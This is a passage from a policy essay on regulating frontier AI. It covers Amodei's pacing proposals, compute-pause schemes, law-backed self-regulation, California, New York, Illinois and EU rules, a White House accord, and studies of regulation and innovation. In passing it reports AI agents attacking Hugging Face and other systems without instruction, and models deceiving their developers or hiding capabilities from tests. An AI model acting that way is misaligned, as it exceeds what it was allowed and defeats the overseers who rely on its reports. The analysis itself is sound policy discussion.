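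The speed limit may slow AI development less than its name suggests. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the proposal would gain about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The forecast is speculative, but that mechanism is plausible, since a company that waits 60 days before using each new model still gets to use all of them. Amodei's fifth principle would have to supply most of the extra time he hopes for.

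### A pause enforced through chips

Others want to stop the largest training runs altogether. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) designed a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. One co-author works for the campaign group PauseAI.

They would enforce the limit in several places, because a determined developer could get around any one of them. Chips would carry tamper-proof caps on the number of operations, or need a fresh licence to keep running. A global registry would track each chip from the factory to its user, and sellers would have to verify their customers' identities. Governments would limit chip production and exports, and auditors would inspect supply chains and computing logs. The authors admit that some of this isn't ready,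 particularly the changes to hardware.

The concentrated chip supply chain may make the plan easier to enforce. Belfield observed that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods that governments control internationally has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose that experts revise the limit based on tests of what models can do with less compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^25 in a little over three years. The limit would apply to more companies as it fell, so a pause enforced this way would provide time but become harder to maintain the longer it lasted.

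Lifland argues for accepting that difficulty. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing domestic development alone can't be enough. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as possible without losing its lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build very powerful AI safely.

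### Why Amodei waited until 2026

Amodei opposed much of this until recently. In 2023 and 2024, he recalls, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or escape human control, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He feared lawmakers would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, as Anthropic had seen happen with its own safety framework. He says requirements that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't covered. A statute is also harder to rewrite than a company's framework. He therefore had mixed feelings about California's S.B. 1047, and Anthropic backed transparency laws instead.

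He thought a pause made even less sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

By June 2026, Mythos had convinced him that the risks were real enough to justify binding rules. By September, he was persuaded that developers also had to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

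His argument against an early pause is partly right, because *d* in the formula above would have been close to zero for alignment research. But developers could have used the time to secure their models against theft, and governments could have trained evaluators, neither of which requires a model that can deceive people. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's proposed regime needed, including organisations able to assess the models, did not yet exist.

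Amodei's argument against early rules is good, but it doesn't justify everything he used it to justify. If nobody knows what to test for, legislators shouldn't write the tests into a statute. They can still create an agency, let it see what developers are doing and authorise it to write the tests later. Anderljung and colleagues proposed roughly this in 2023. Amodei himself now worries that governments' early actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI, which is about what one would expect if they don't start legislating until the danger is clear.

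The same thing happened to him on a smaller scale in 2026. In June he warned that anything stricter than aviation-style testing would get ahead of the evidence. By September he wanted to slow the whole industry, and by November he wanted the government to be able to stop a training run. His views changed in five months, faster than Congress usually passes a bill. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who wrote that the pacing ideas were so new in October that the company hadn't worked out whether it could put them into policy language.

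Waiting for evidence is a sensible general policy only if a small harm is likely to come before the large one and the government can act in between. Hacking has followed this pattern so far. Anthropic found Mythos's abilities before a general release, and the attack on Hugging Face did little damage. Biological weapons may not follow it. Amodei points out that attackers using them have a strong advantage over defenders and that the catastrophe could be much worse. The argument for waiting fits 2023 reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the next danger.

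### Incumbents, motives and "safe enough"

Approval regimes tend to protect companies that already have approval, but the direct costs of compliance are unlikely to have that effect at the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten American firms building frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. Belfield expects compliance to add a small fraction of that cost. But he assumed one or two frontier training runs a year, and developers now replace their models every few months, so they would face reviews more often.

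Delay is the bigger worry, because a company with a popular product can survive a three-month review more easily than a challenger that is running out of money. A deadline for the reviewer would help with testing. Pacing could entrench incumbents more than testing does, because if everyone has to slow down, whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead. Pacing has no equally simple fix, though Amodei's waiting period might hold back the leader most if a rival that catches up doesn't have to wait.

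Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require. Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank examiners have power because the government sends them, but Karpf expects that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of its employees' pay will eventually apply for a job there.

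Investors don't seem to have expected the November plan to hurt the company. In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, even though Anthropic was delaying its own next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the October draft supports Karpf's argument better because it shows how much a company can narrow a general principle it proposed when it also writes the details.

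That is a good reason for Congress to write its own bill, but not to reject mandatory testing, which people with no stake in Anthropic also support. Lifland thinks Amodei's plans are far too weak, but he still endorses the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Legislators could answer much of Karpf's criticism by having the government choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

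The hardest objection is that there is no agreed test for "safe enough". US guidance for airliners requires that a failure capable of destroying the aircraft happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work with that figure because they have decades of data on how aircraft fail. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for AI, and that tests for known dangers can't rule out unknown ones. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its June framework that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline and that the company is surer of some of its proposals than others.

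Lifland expects contested decisions whatever the law says, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies. Developers already decide that their models are safe enough, using immature tests and with a lot of money at stake. An outside reviewer would have to use the same tests, but would at least remove the financial conflict of interest.

No reviewer could prove a frontier model safe. Testers who get a model to plan a biological attack have shown that it is dangerous, but if they fail, the model may be harmless or they may not have tried the right prompts. A developer could realistically show, at most, that competent outsiders searched hard for a few specific dangers and didn't find them. A law could require that much today, provided it also stated how long the search may take and whether the developer may release the model if the results are unclear.

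## The case for developer self-regulation backed by law

A law that requires a competent search for dangers depends on people who are able to do the search, and most of them work for the developers. Under law-backed self-regulation, developers therefore write their own safety rules, and the law requires them to publish and follow those rules. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), calling it enforced self-regulation. Their examples came from industries such as coal mining and pharmaceuticals, but California and the European Union now apply versions of the idea to frontier models.

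### What developers can do before a legislature can

A developer holds the model's parameters and training records, and its staff see the model misbehave months before outsiders do. They can remove the safeguards and repeat a test overnight. A government agency has to ask for access and then find people who know how to use it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, has a budget of $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch* (2026), a paper from Third Way, a centrist think tank that wants mandatory testing.

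Developers can also rewrite a safety framework in weeks, and they can act when there is no statute. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and eight more joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented these as steps to take while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action". An executive order followed that October, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress never passed a law, so the commitments, though useful as a stopgap, lasted much longer than a stopgap should.

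Even critics of self-regulation accept that early legislation has its dangers. Tom Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama and now writes for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), he warns that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today", which makes their rules hard to adapt. He still thinks the public needs rules, because without them companies act in their own interest. An essay in the conservative magazine City Journal instead argues that self-regulation is the approach most likely to produce sensible measures.

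Anthropic makes a more ambitious argument, which it calls a "race to the top". If one developer adopts a costly safety practice and still does well, its rivals lose their excuse for not adopting it. Customers and job applicants begin to ask why they haven't, and the practice spreads. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

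The sequence fits the claim but doesn't prove that Anthropic's example was the cause. The British government was asking companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at the next summit, in Seoul. Companies may have copied Anthropic, responded to governments, or both. Copying a document is also much easier than copying an expensive safeguard.

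### What the law adds

A voluntary rule binds only the companies that choose to follow it. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend a month on extra safety tests. If both do, neither loses customers, but if only one does, the other releases first and gains $200 million in business. Each would like both to test, but has a strong financial reason not to test alone. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows for this problem by letting the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

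The law can put a floor under this competition by making both companies test, including one that never signed anything. The penalty has to be large enough, though. A developer that would gain $200 million by skipping the tests has a financial reason to comply only if

*chance of being caught* × *penalty* > $200 million

A $1 million fine can't achieve that even if regulators catch every violation, but a $900 million fine can if they catch more than about 22% of them. Bad publicity and lost contracts add to the penalty, so a small fine still has some value, but a law that relies on them gets most of its deterrent effect from the market.

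The law can also let outsiders check whether a developer's claims are true. Without this, customers can't easily distinguish a developer that tests thoroughly from one that merely describes its testing well, so the careful developer gets little reward for its work. A race to the top therefore needs outside checking more than its supporters tend to acknowledge.

### Enforced self-regulation and its missing step

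In Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, each company writes rules for its own operations and submits them to a government agency. The agency approves the rules or sends them back, and if the company won't write adequate ones, the government imposes its own. A compliance group inside the company does most of the inspecting, and if managers overrule the group, its director must report this to the agency. Breaking an approved rule is an offence.

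They also proposed an enforcement pyramid, in which regulators begin with persuasion and then move up to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of a licence. Most cases end near the bottom of the pyramid because companies know the regulator can impose harsher penalties. A regulator that has only the most severe penalty will rarely dare to use it, and companies learn to ignore a regulator that can only persuade.

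The approval step prevents a company from writing itself an easy rule. If nobody has to approve the framework, a developer can promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" and never break its word. Fines for breaking the framework make this worse, because the more a developer promises, the more it can be fined for. The American state laws lack this step, which I think is their most important weakness as self-regulation backed by law.

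Before approving a developer's framework, officials must judge whether it is adequate, which takes much of the expertise whose scarcity made self-regulation attractive. But reviewing a framework takes less expertise than writing one, and five or ten frameworks are a manageable number.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government address this shortage by creating a market for regulation. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey it. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, and could pay salaries that no civil service would match. The government would oversee the regulators and withdraw the licence of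 any that let dangerous conduct through.

Developers might hire whichever private regulator was easiest to please. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results. That could work for driverless cars, since officials can count crashes. But five years without an engineered pandemic would not show whether a regulator of frontier models was excellent or merely lucky. There are also so few frontier developers that losing one client could ruin a regulator, which would make it reluctant to fail a model.

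Brokers in the United States already work under a related system. They must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes binding rules for its members, subject to approval by a government agency. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that AI has the beginnings of such a body in the Frontier Model Forum, to which every major frontier lab except xAI belongs. The forum lacks the compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight that distinguish FINRA from a voluntary association.

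Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until the summer of 2026, favoured a FINRA-style body over the federal agency Amodei wanted, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. But like Amodei and Altman, he wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as a break with the industry's habit of reporting on itself.

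### Who should look for the harm

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) uses an economic model to examine how a company and a regulator should divide the work of finding out what harm a new product might do. The company splits its resources between developing the product and investigating its harms. Investigating more makes the company more likely to find a harm but less likely to get the product to work. The regulator can act only after the product is on the market. If the harm is known, the regulator either bans the product or allows it and imposes a fine. If the harm is unknown, the regulator can pay for an investigation or try to ban the product without proof.

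Their first result is that the company or the regulator, whichever can investigate harm more easily, should do most of the investigating. When a company investigates, what it mainly gives up is innovation. In aerospace, development needs scarce capital and talent, and the methods for assessing harm are well established, so the regulator should take the lead. On digital platforms, companies can spare the resources more easily and outsiders struggle to see what is happening, so the companies should take the lead.

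The right balance between self-regulation and government regulation of frontier AI probably depends on the danger. A developer can find out more easily than anyone else whether its model deceives the people training it. Intelligence agencies know more about which hacking abilities would threaten a military network, and they can't share everything they know with a company.

The second result is that fines, bans and investigations can lead the regulator to the best decision after release, but they give the company no incentive to look for harm beforehand. Suppose a company's chance of success equals the share of its resources it spends on development, and a successful product earns $100 million. Moving 10% of its resources from development to investigation lowers its expected profit by $10 million. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, the company gets nothing in return, because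 a discovery can only lead to a fine.

Now suppose the product looks so risky that the regulator bans it unless somebody has established the harm. If somebody has, the regulator allows the product but fines the company the full $100 million. The company earns nothing whether it investigates or not. If the law instead capped the fine at $60 million, a company that investigated successfully would keep $40 million. If it devoted a share *p* of its resources to investigation, its expected profit would be *p* × (1 − *p*) × $40 million, which is highest when *p* is one half. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Figueroa and colleagues conclude that lawmakers sometimes have to accept worse decisions by the regulator to get the company to investigate at all.

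In the model, each competing company investigates less than a monopolist would, because it might lose the whole market while it investigates. But the chance that at least one company finds the harm can still be higher than under a monopoly, because several are looking.

Some of the economic model's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. Governments can test an AI model before release. The company in the economic model can't easily alter its product, but an AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability can often add a safeguard, which gives it a reason to look. The economic model also assumes that any harm the company discovers becomes public, whereas an AI developer can keep quiet. I therefore take the economic model as a reason for the law to penalise a company heavily for hiding what it found or refusing to look, and more lightly for having found something, rather than as a reason to avoid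 fines.

### Four arrangements compared

Governments have settled on very different mixtures of private rules and public force.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal officials, in talks with developers | Federal officials, if the developer agrees | No penalty |
| State laws | Each developer, on topics set by the state | State officials; in Illinois, also an independent auditor | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
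| EU code of practice | Independent experts write the code, and each developer writes a framework under it | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the underlying law |
| White House accord | Each developer, under four broad headings | Auditors and directors of the company | No penalty |

### Executive Order 14409

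The June order, as published in the Federal Register, offers developers a voluntary review. A company may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which might be banks or power companies that need time to repair their software. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the partners get the model.

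A draft from May had allowed 90 days. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump had been due to sign it but delayed after objections from industry, including from David Sacks. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives argued the longer period would slow product releases. That is surely true of a company that replaces its models every few months. Nobody seems to have shown that 30 days is long enough for the tests, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes among the order's possible gaps a review too short to identify the risks.

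Developers reviewed the detailed framework at the White House on August 4, but the administration decided not to publish it. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Some of the framework's contents have been reported anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Open-weight models appear to be excluded. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and even the developer's staff would have limited access to it. If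 the report of limited staff access is right, the framework goes further than many public proposals, which don't cover a company's internal use of an unreleased model.

Companies were reportedly told to submit models for testing as close to launch as possible. This means testers examine nearly the same product that customers will get, but a developer that learns of a serious problem a month before launch will be reluctant to fix it properly.

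People who agree on little else have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Keeping the hacking tests classified makes sense, because a developer that knew what they look for could train its model to hide it. But that doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, including who makes the decision and how a company can contest it.

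The order does not penalize companies that stay out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's guide for clients, that these companies may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other developers' models. An analyst quoted by PPC Land expects the leading American labs to take part, if only to head off stricter regulation.

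Developers also know what the government can do without the order Trump signed on June 2. On June 12, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and effectively took the model off the market until the company had strengthened its security. OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9. In Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, the federal government has persuasion at the bottom and something close to the top sanction, with almost nothing in between. A developer can't tell whether a disagreement will lead to another meeting or to its product being taken off the market. Ordinary fines under published rules would be less severe than losing a product and easier to plan for.

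### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's S.B. 53 comes closest to pure law-backed self-regulation. A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The law requires the framework to cover certain topics but leaves the developer to decide how to handle them. These topics include how the developer determines that a capability could cause a catastrophe, what it does then, how it protects the model from theft and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

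The developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophe, model theft or tampering that leads to injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody may fall outside all four categories, even though a regulator would learn a lot from a report of it.

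S.B. 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The employee protection may be the law's strongest check, because employees can see things that no state official would know to ask for. The attorney general enforces developers' duties under the law with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act, which forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A repeat violation could cost $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, dropping that prohibition and cutting the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law kept its shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and created an office in the state's Department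 of Financial Services to oversee developers. A permanent office could build up expertise that a busy attorney general lacks.

Illinois adds an independent audit. An auditor can check whether the company did what its framework promised. This matters a great deal if the framework is demanding, but a company with a vague framework can pass the audit by doing very little.

### The EU code of practice

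The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives little detail on how. A code of practice published in July 2025 provides that detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than a thousand participants contributed, including developers, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

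Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, as in California, but it has to consider four specified dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the developer defines in advance how much it will accept, and it may not go ahead if the risk is higher. It sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each new model. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, for major disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms.

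The Commission gained its power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. For a company with $30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $900 million, enough to deter the developer in the earlier example if there were a reasonable chance of detection. The EU also comes closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's approval step. Developers don't need the AI Office to approve their framework before a release, but the Office can find the framework inadequate and act on that finding.

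The trade-off is that developers have to produce much more paperwork than in California. The code also took almost a year to write, so revising it will be slower than revising a company's own framework. Experts drafted it before anyone had seen a model like Mythos. Its general duties to look for new risks and update assessments should help, but they depend on the AI Office having staff who can recognise an inadequate assessment.

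### The White House accord and Wheeler's objection

On September 29, 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

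1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems are fixed.

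The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Large banks have similar layers, but government examiners also inspect the banks and can punish them. Under the accord, the outside auditor reports to the company's own directors, who owe their main duty to the company and its shareholders. The board committee is still worth having because, in a company with weak safety staff, a director who has received a written warning can't later claim ignorance, and a court may find that warning useful.

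Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei had earlier said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making such decisions. When an interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune.

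Wheeler makes the same point central to his case against self-regulation. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he asks whether AI's rules will be written by the people who wield its power or by democratic institutions answerable to the public, and writes that "Power does not regulate itself." He applies this objection to the accord in Brookings' *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, arguing that it leaves the companies to define their own oversight. Brookings' earlier *With AI, we need both competition and safety* called for an enforceable agreement on standards that apply to everyone, because otherwise some companies would cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences.

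Wheeler asks who may decide what risks other people have to bear. Defenders of self-regulation usually reply that companies know more, which is a good answer to a different question, how to run a test. An engineer at Anthropic may be the best person to estimate that a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic, but that knowledge doesn't give the engineer any special authority to accept the risk on behalf of everyone who might catch the disease.

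Law-backed self-regulation can meet this objection if legislators set the acceptable level of risk, or at least appoint somebody who can reject the level a company chooses, and leave the methods to the developers. The EU has roughly the second arrangement. California requires a company to disclose its choice, so voters can see it and demand a stricter law. New York's legislature voted to forbid unreasonable risks but dropped the ban in negotiations, which left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

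## How much regulation slows innovation

Legislators who consider taking that decision back from developers are usually told that they will lose the industry. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in early 2025 that the European Union was "late to the race" because its digital rules had stifled progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Economists have been measuring how regulation affects innovation in other industries since the 1970s, and their results depend heavily on the type of rule they studied.

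### Bradford's argument that the choice is false

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford accepts that Europe is far behind. European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, while American companies make up 73%. Unlike Vance, she blames a digital market still split along national lines, thin capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and the lack of an immigration policy that would attract foreign engineers.

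Her best evidence is that Google and Facebook were founded, in 1998 and 2004, when Europe barely regulated the digital economy. The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 shielded platforms from liability much as American law did, and the Commission didn't open its first antitrust investigation into Google until 2010. Europe had a data-protection directive from 1995, but it was weaker than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that replaced it in 2018. If strict rules were the main obstacle, Europe should have produced a company like Google before it adopted them.

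The legal scholar Anupam Chander, whom Bradford is answering, thinks even the early privacy rules "hobbled internet startups" in Europe. Both compare two economies that differ in dozens of ways, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Bradford does show that other factors are enough to explain the gap, but not that digital regulation did no harm.

Bradford adds that Europe's rules have mostly affected the American giants, which kept innovating. She concedes that they might have innovated more without the rules. Their survival is also little evidence of how the rules affected startups that never got going.

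Most of her four causes are also forms of regulation, such as bankruptcy codes and visa rules, so her argument is that digital rules matter less than other laws. The first cause gives some support to the American companies that want a single national standard. The Commission defended the AI Act on the same grounds, arguing that the alternative was a patchwork of national rules.

### Porter's hypothesis

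The business economist Michael Porter argued that a well-designed rule can prompt innovations whose gains, which he called "innovation offsets", sometimes exceed the cost of complying. For example, a company that has to cut pollution may redesign its process and find that the new one is also cheaper. If other countries later adopt the rule, the company will already have a product that meets it.

A company shouldn't need a law to make it adopt a profitable process. Managers do overlook some profitable changes, but probably not often enough for regulation to pay for itself. A more modest claim is that rules change the direction of innovation. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished market innovation, which a company can sell, from social innovation, such as cleaner air, which it can't. A rule may reduce market innovation while increasing social innovation.

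Bradford cites Apple as a company that achieved both privacy and innovation. In April 2021, Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Meta later said the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, while Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply. But Apple did this largely as a business strategy, so the example shows that customers will reward privacy, not that a law makes companies inventive.

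The EU's carbon market is a better test because it covers only industrial plants above a certain size. In 2016 the economists Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared companies in the scheme with similar companies outside it. They found that the scheme increased the regulated companies' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% without reducing their other patenting. Porter's effect therefore seems real but modest. However, the scheme charges companies for each tonne of carbon and lets them choose how to cut emissions. An AI developer has less to invent when it only has to publish a document.

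### Apps after the GDPR

The most alarming figures about digital regulation come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which used quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been disappearing before the GDPR, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it took effect. About a third of all apps left the store around that time, and the number of new apps entering each quarter fell by 47.2%. The economists used a model of the market to estimate that consumers would be 32% worse off in the long run.

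The study acknowledges that it has no real control group. The GDPR protects Europeans wherever the developer is, so nearly every app was affected. In the following year, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of those from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. These figures leave open whether the GDPR caused the disappearances.

In a 2022 response, University of Oxford researchers attributed the loss of apps to Google, which was clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store for the first time in ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total in its store hardly changed that spring.

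This seriously weakens the claim about apps that left. The claim about apps that never arrived holds up better, because Janßen and colleagues found that new entries also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably did deter a lot of new apps, though "a third of all apps" is not a reliable measure of the damage.

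Some of the losses were also an intended effect of the law. Of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. The study does not estimate the value of the privacy gained.

The paper's most useful idea is that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters thousands of apps that would have failed also deters a few that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall.

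### French companies with 49 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and take on other duties. In *The impact of regulation on innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to study how the duties affect innovation, counting the patents of 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007.

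In the French data, the share of companies that patent rises steadily with size until just below 50 employees, where it suddenly drops. The economists also looked at manufacturers whose export markets had grown for reasons outside their control. Most patented more as a result, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. They seem to have avoided growth that would take them to 50 employees.

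Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Their design is more convincing than the app study's because companies on both sides of the threshold face the same economy, and American and British data show no similar change. But the national figure depends on a model as well as on this comparison, and it leaves out any benefits of the rules to French workers.

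The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical ones. A company that expects to exceed the 50-employee threshold anyway would rather do so with a big invention that takes it well past it.

Other labour laws seem to have had the opposite effect. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who compared American states that adopted protections against unfair dismissal at different times. Innovation rose where the laws applied, perhaps because employees will put more into a risky idea if their employer can't fire them once it works. But another team that studied the same laws found that employment and productivity fell. Both findings could be right because they concern different outcomes, so the effect a study reports may depend on what it measured.

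### New drugs after 1962

American drug law is the closest precedent for licensing frontier models. Before 1962, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency didn't object within a fixed time. In 1962, Congress also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the deadline.

The average number of new drugs fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many there would have been without the law. He fitted an equation to 15 years of earlier data, relating new drugs mainly to market size, and used it to forecast the later years. The forecast was about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the new rules. He then weighed the lost benefit of the missing drugs against the money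 patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and concluded that the law was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed out that Peltzman's method counts the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law. Chemists may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Safety testing was becoming more elaborate regardless of the law. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, had also made doctors and companies more cautious.

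Grabowski and his co-authors proposed Britain as a control, since its companies were similar but its rules were different. Peltzman had already made a rough version of this comparison. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for each British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. This suggests that America introduced about 54% fewer new drugs than it otherwise would have, while Peltzman's equation gives 66% for the same years. The 54% estimate may be too low, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and would have dropped some drugs that couldn't pass there. Grabowski and his co-authors concluded that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. So Peltzman probably overstated the effect, but it was very large on any of these estimates.

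The burden also varied by company size. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990), which also used Britain as the control, found that small American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest companies apparently benefited overall, because they gained more from weaker competition than they lost from a moderate decline in their own research.

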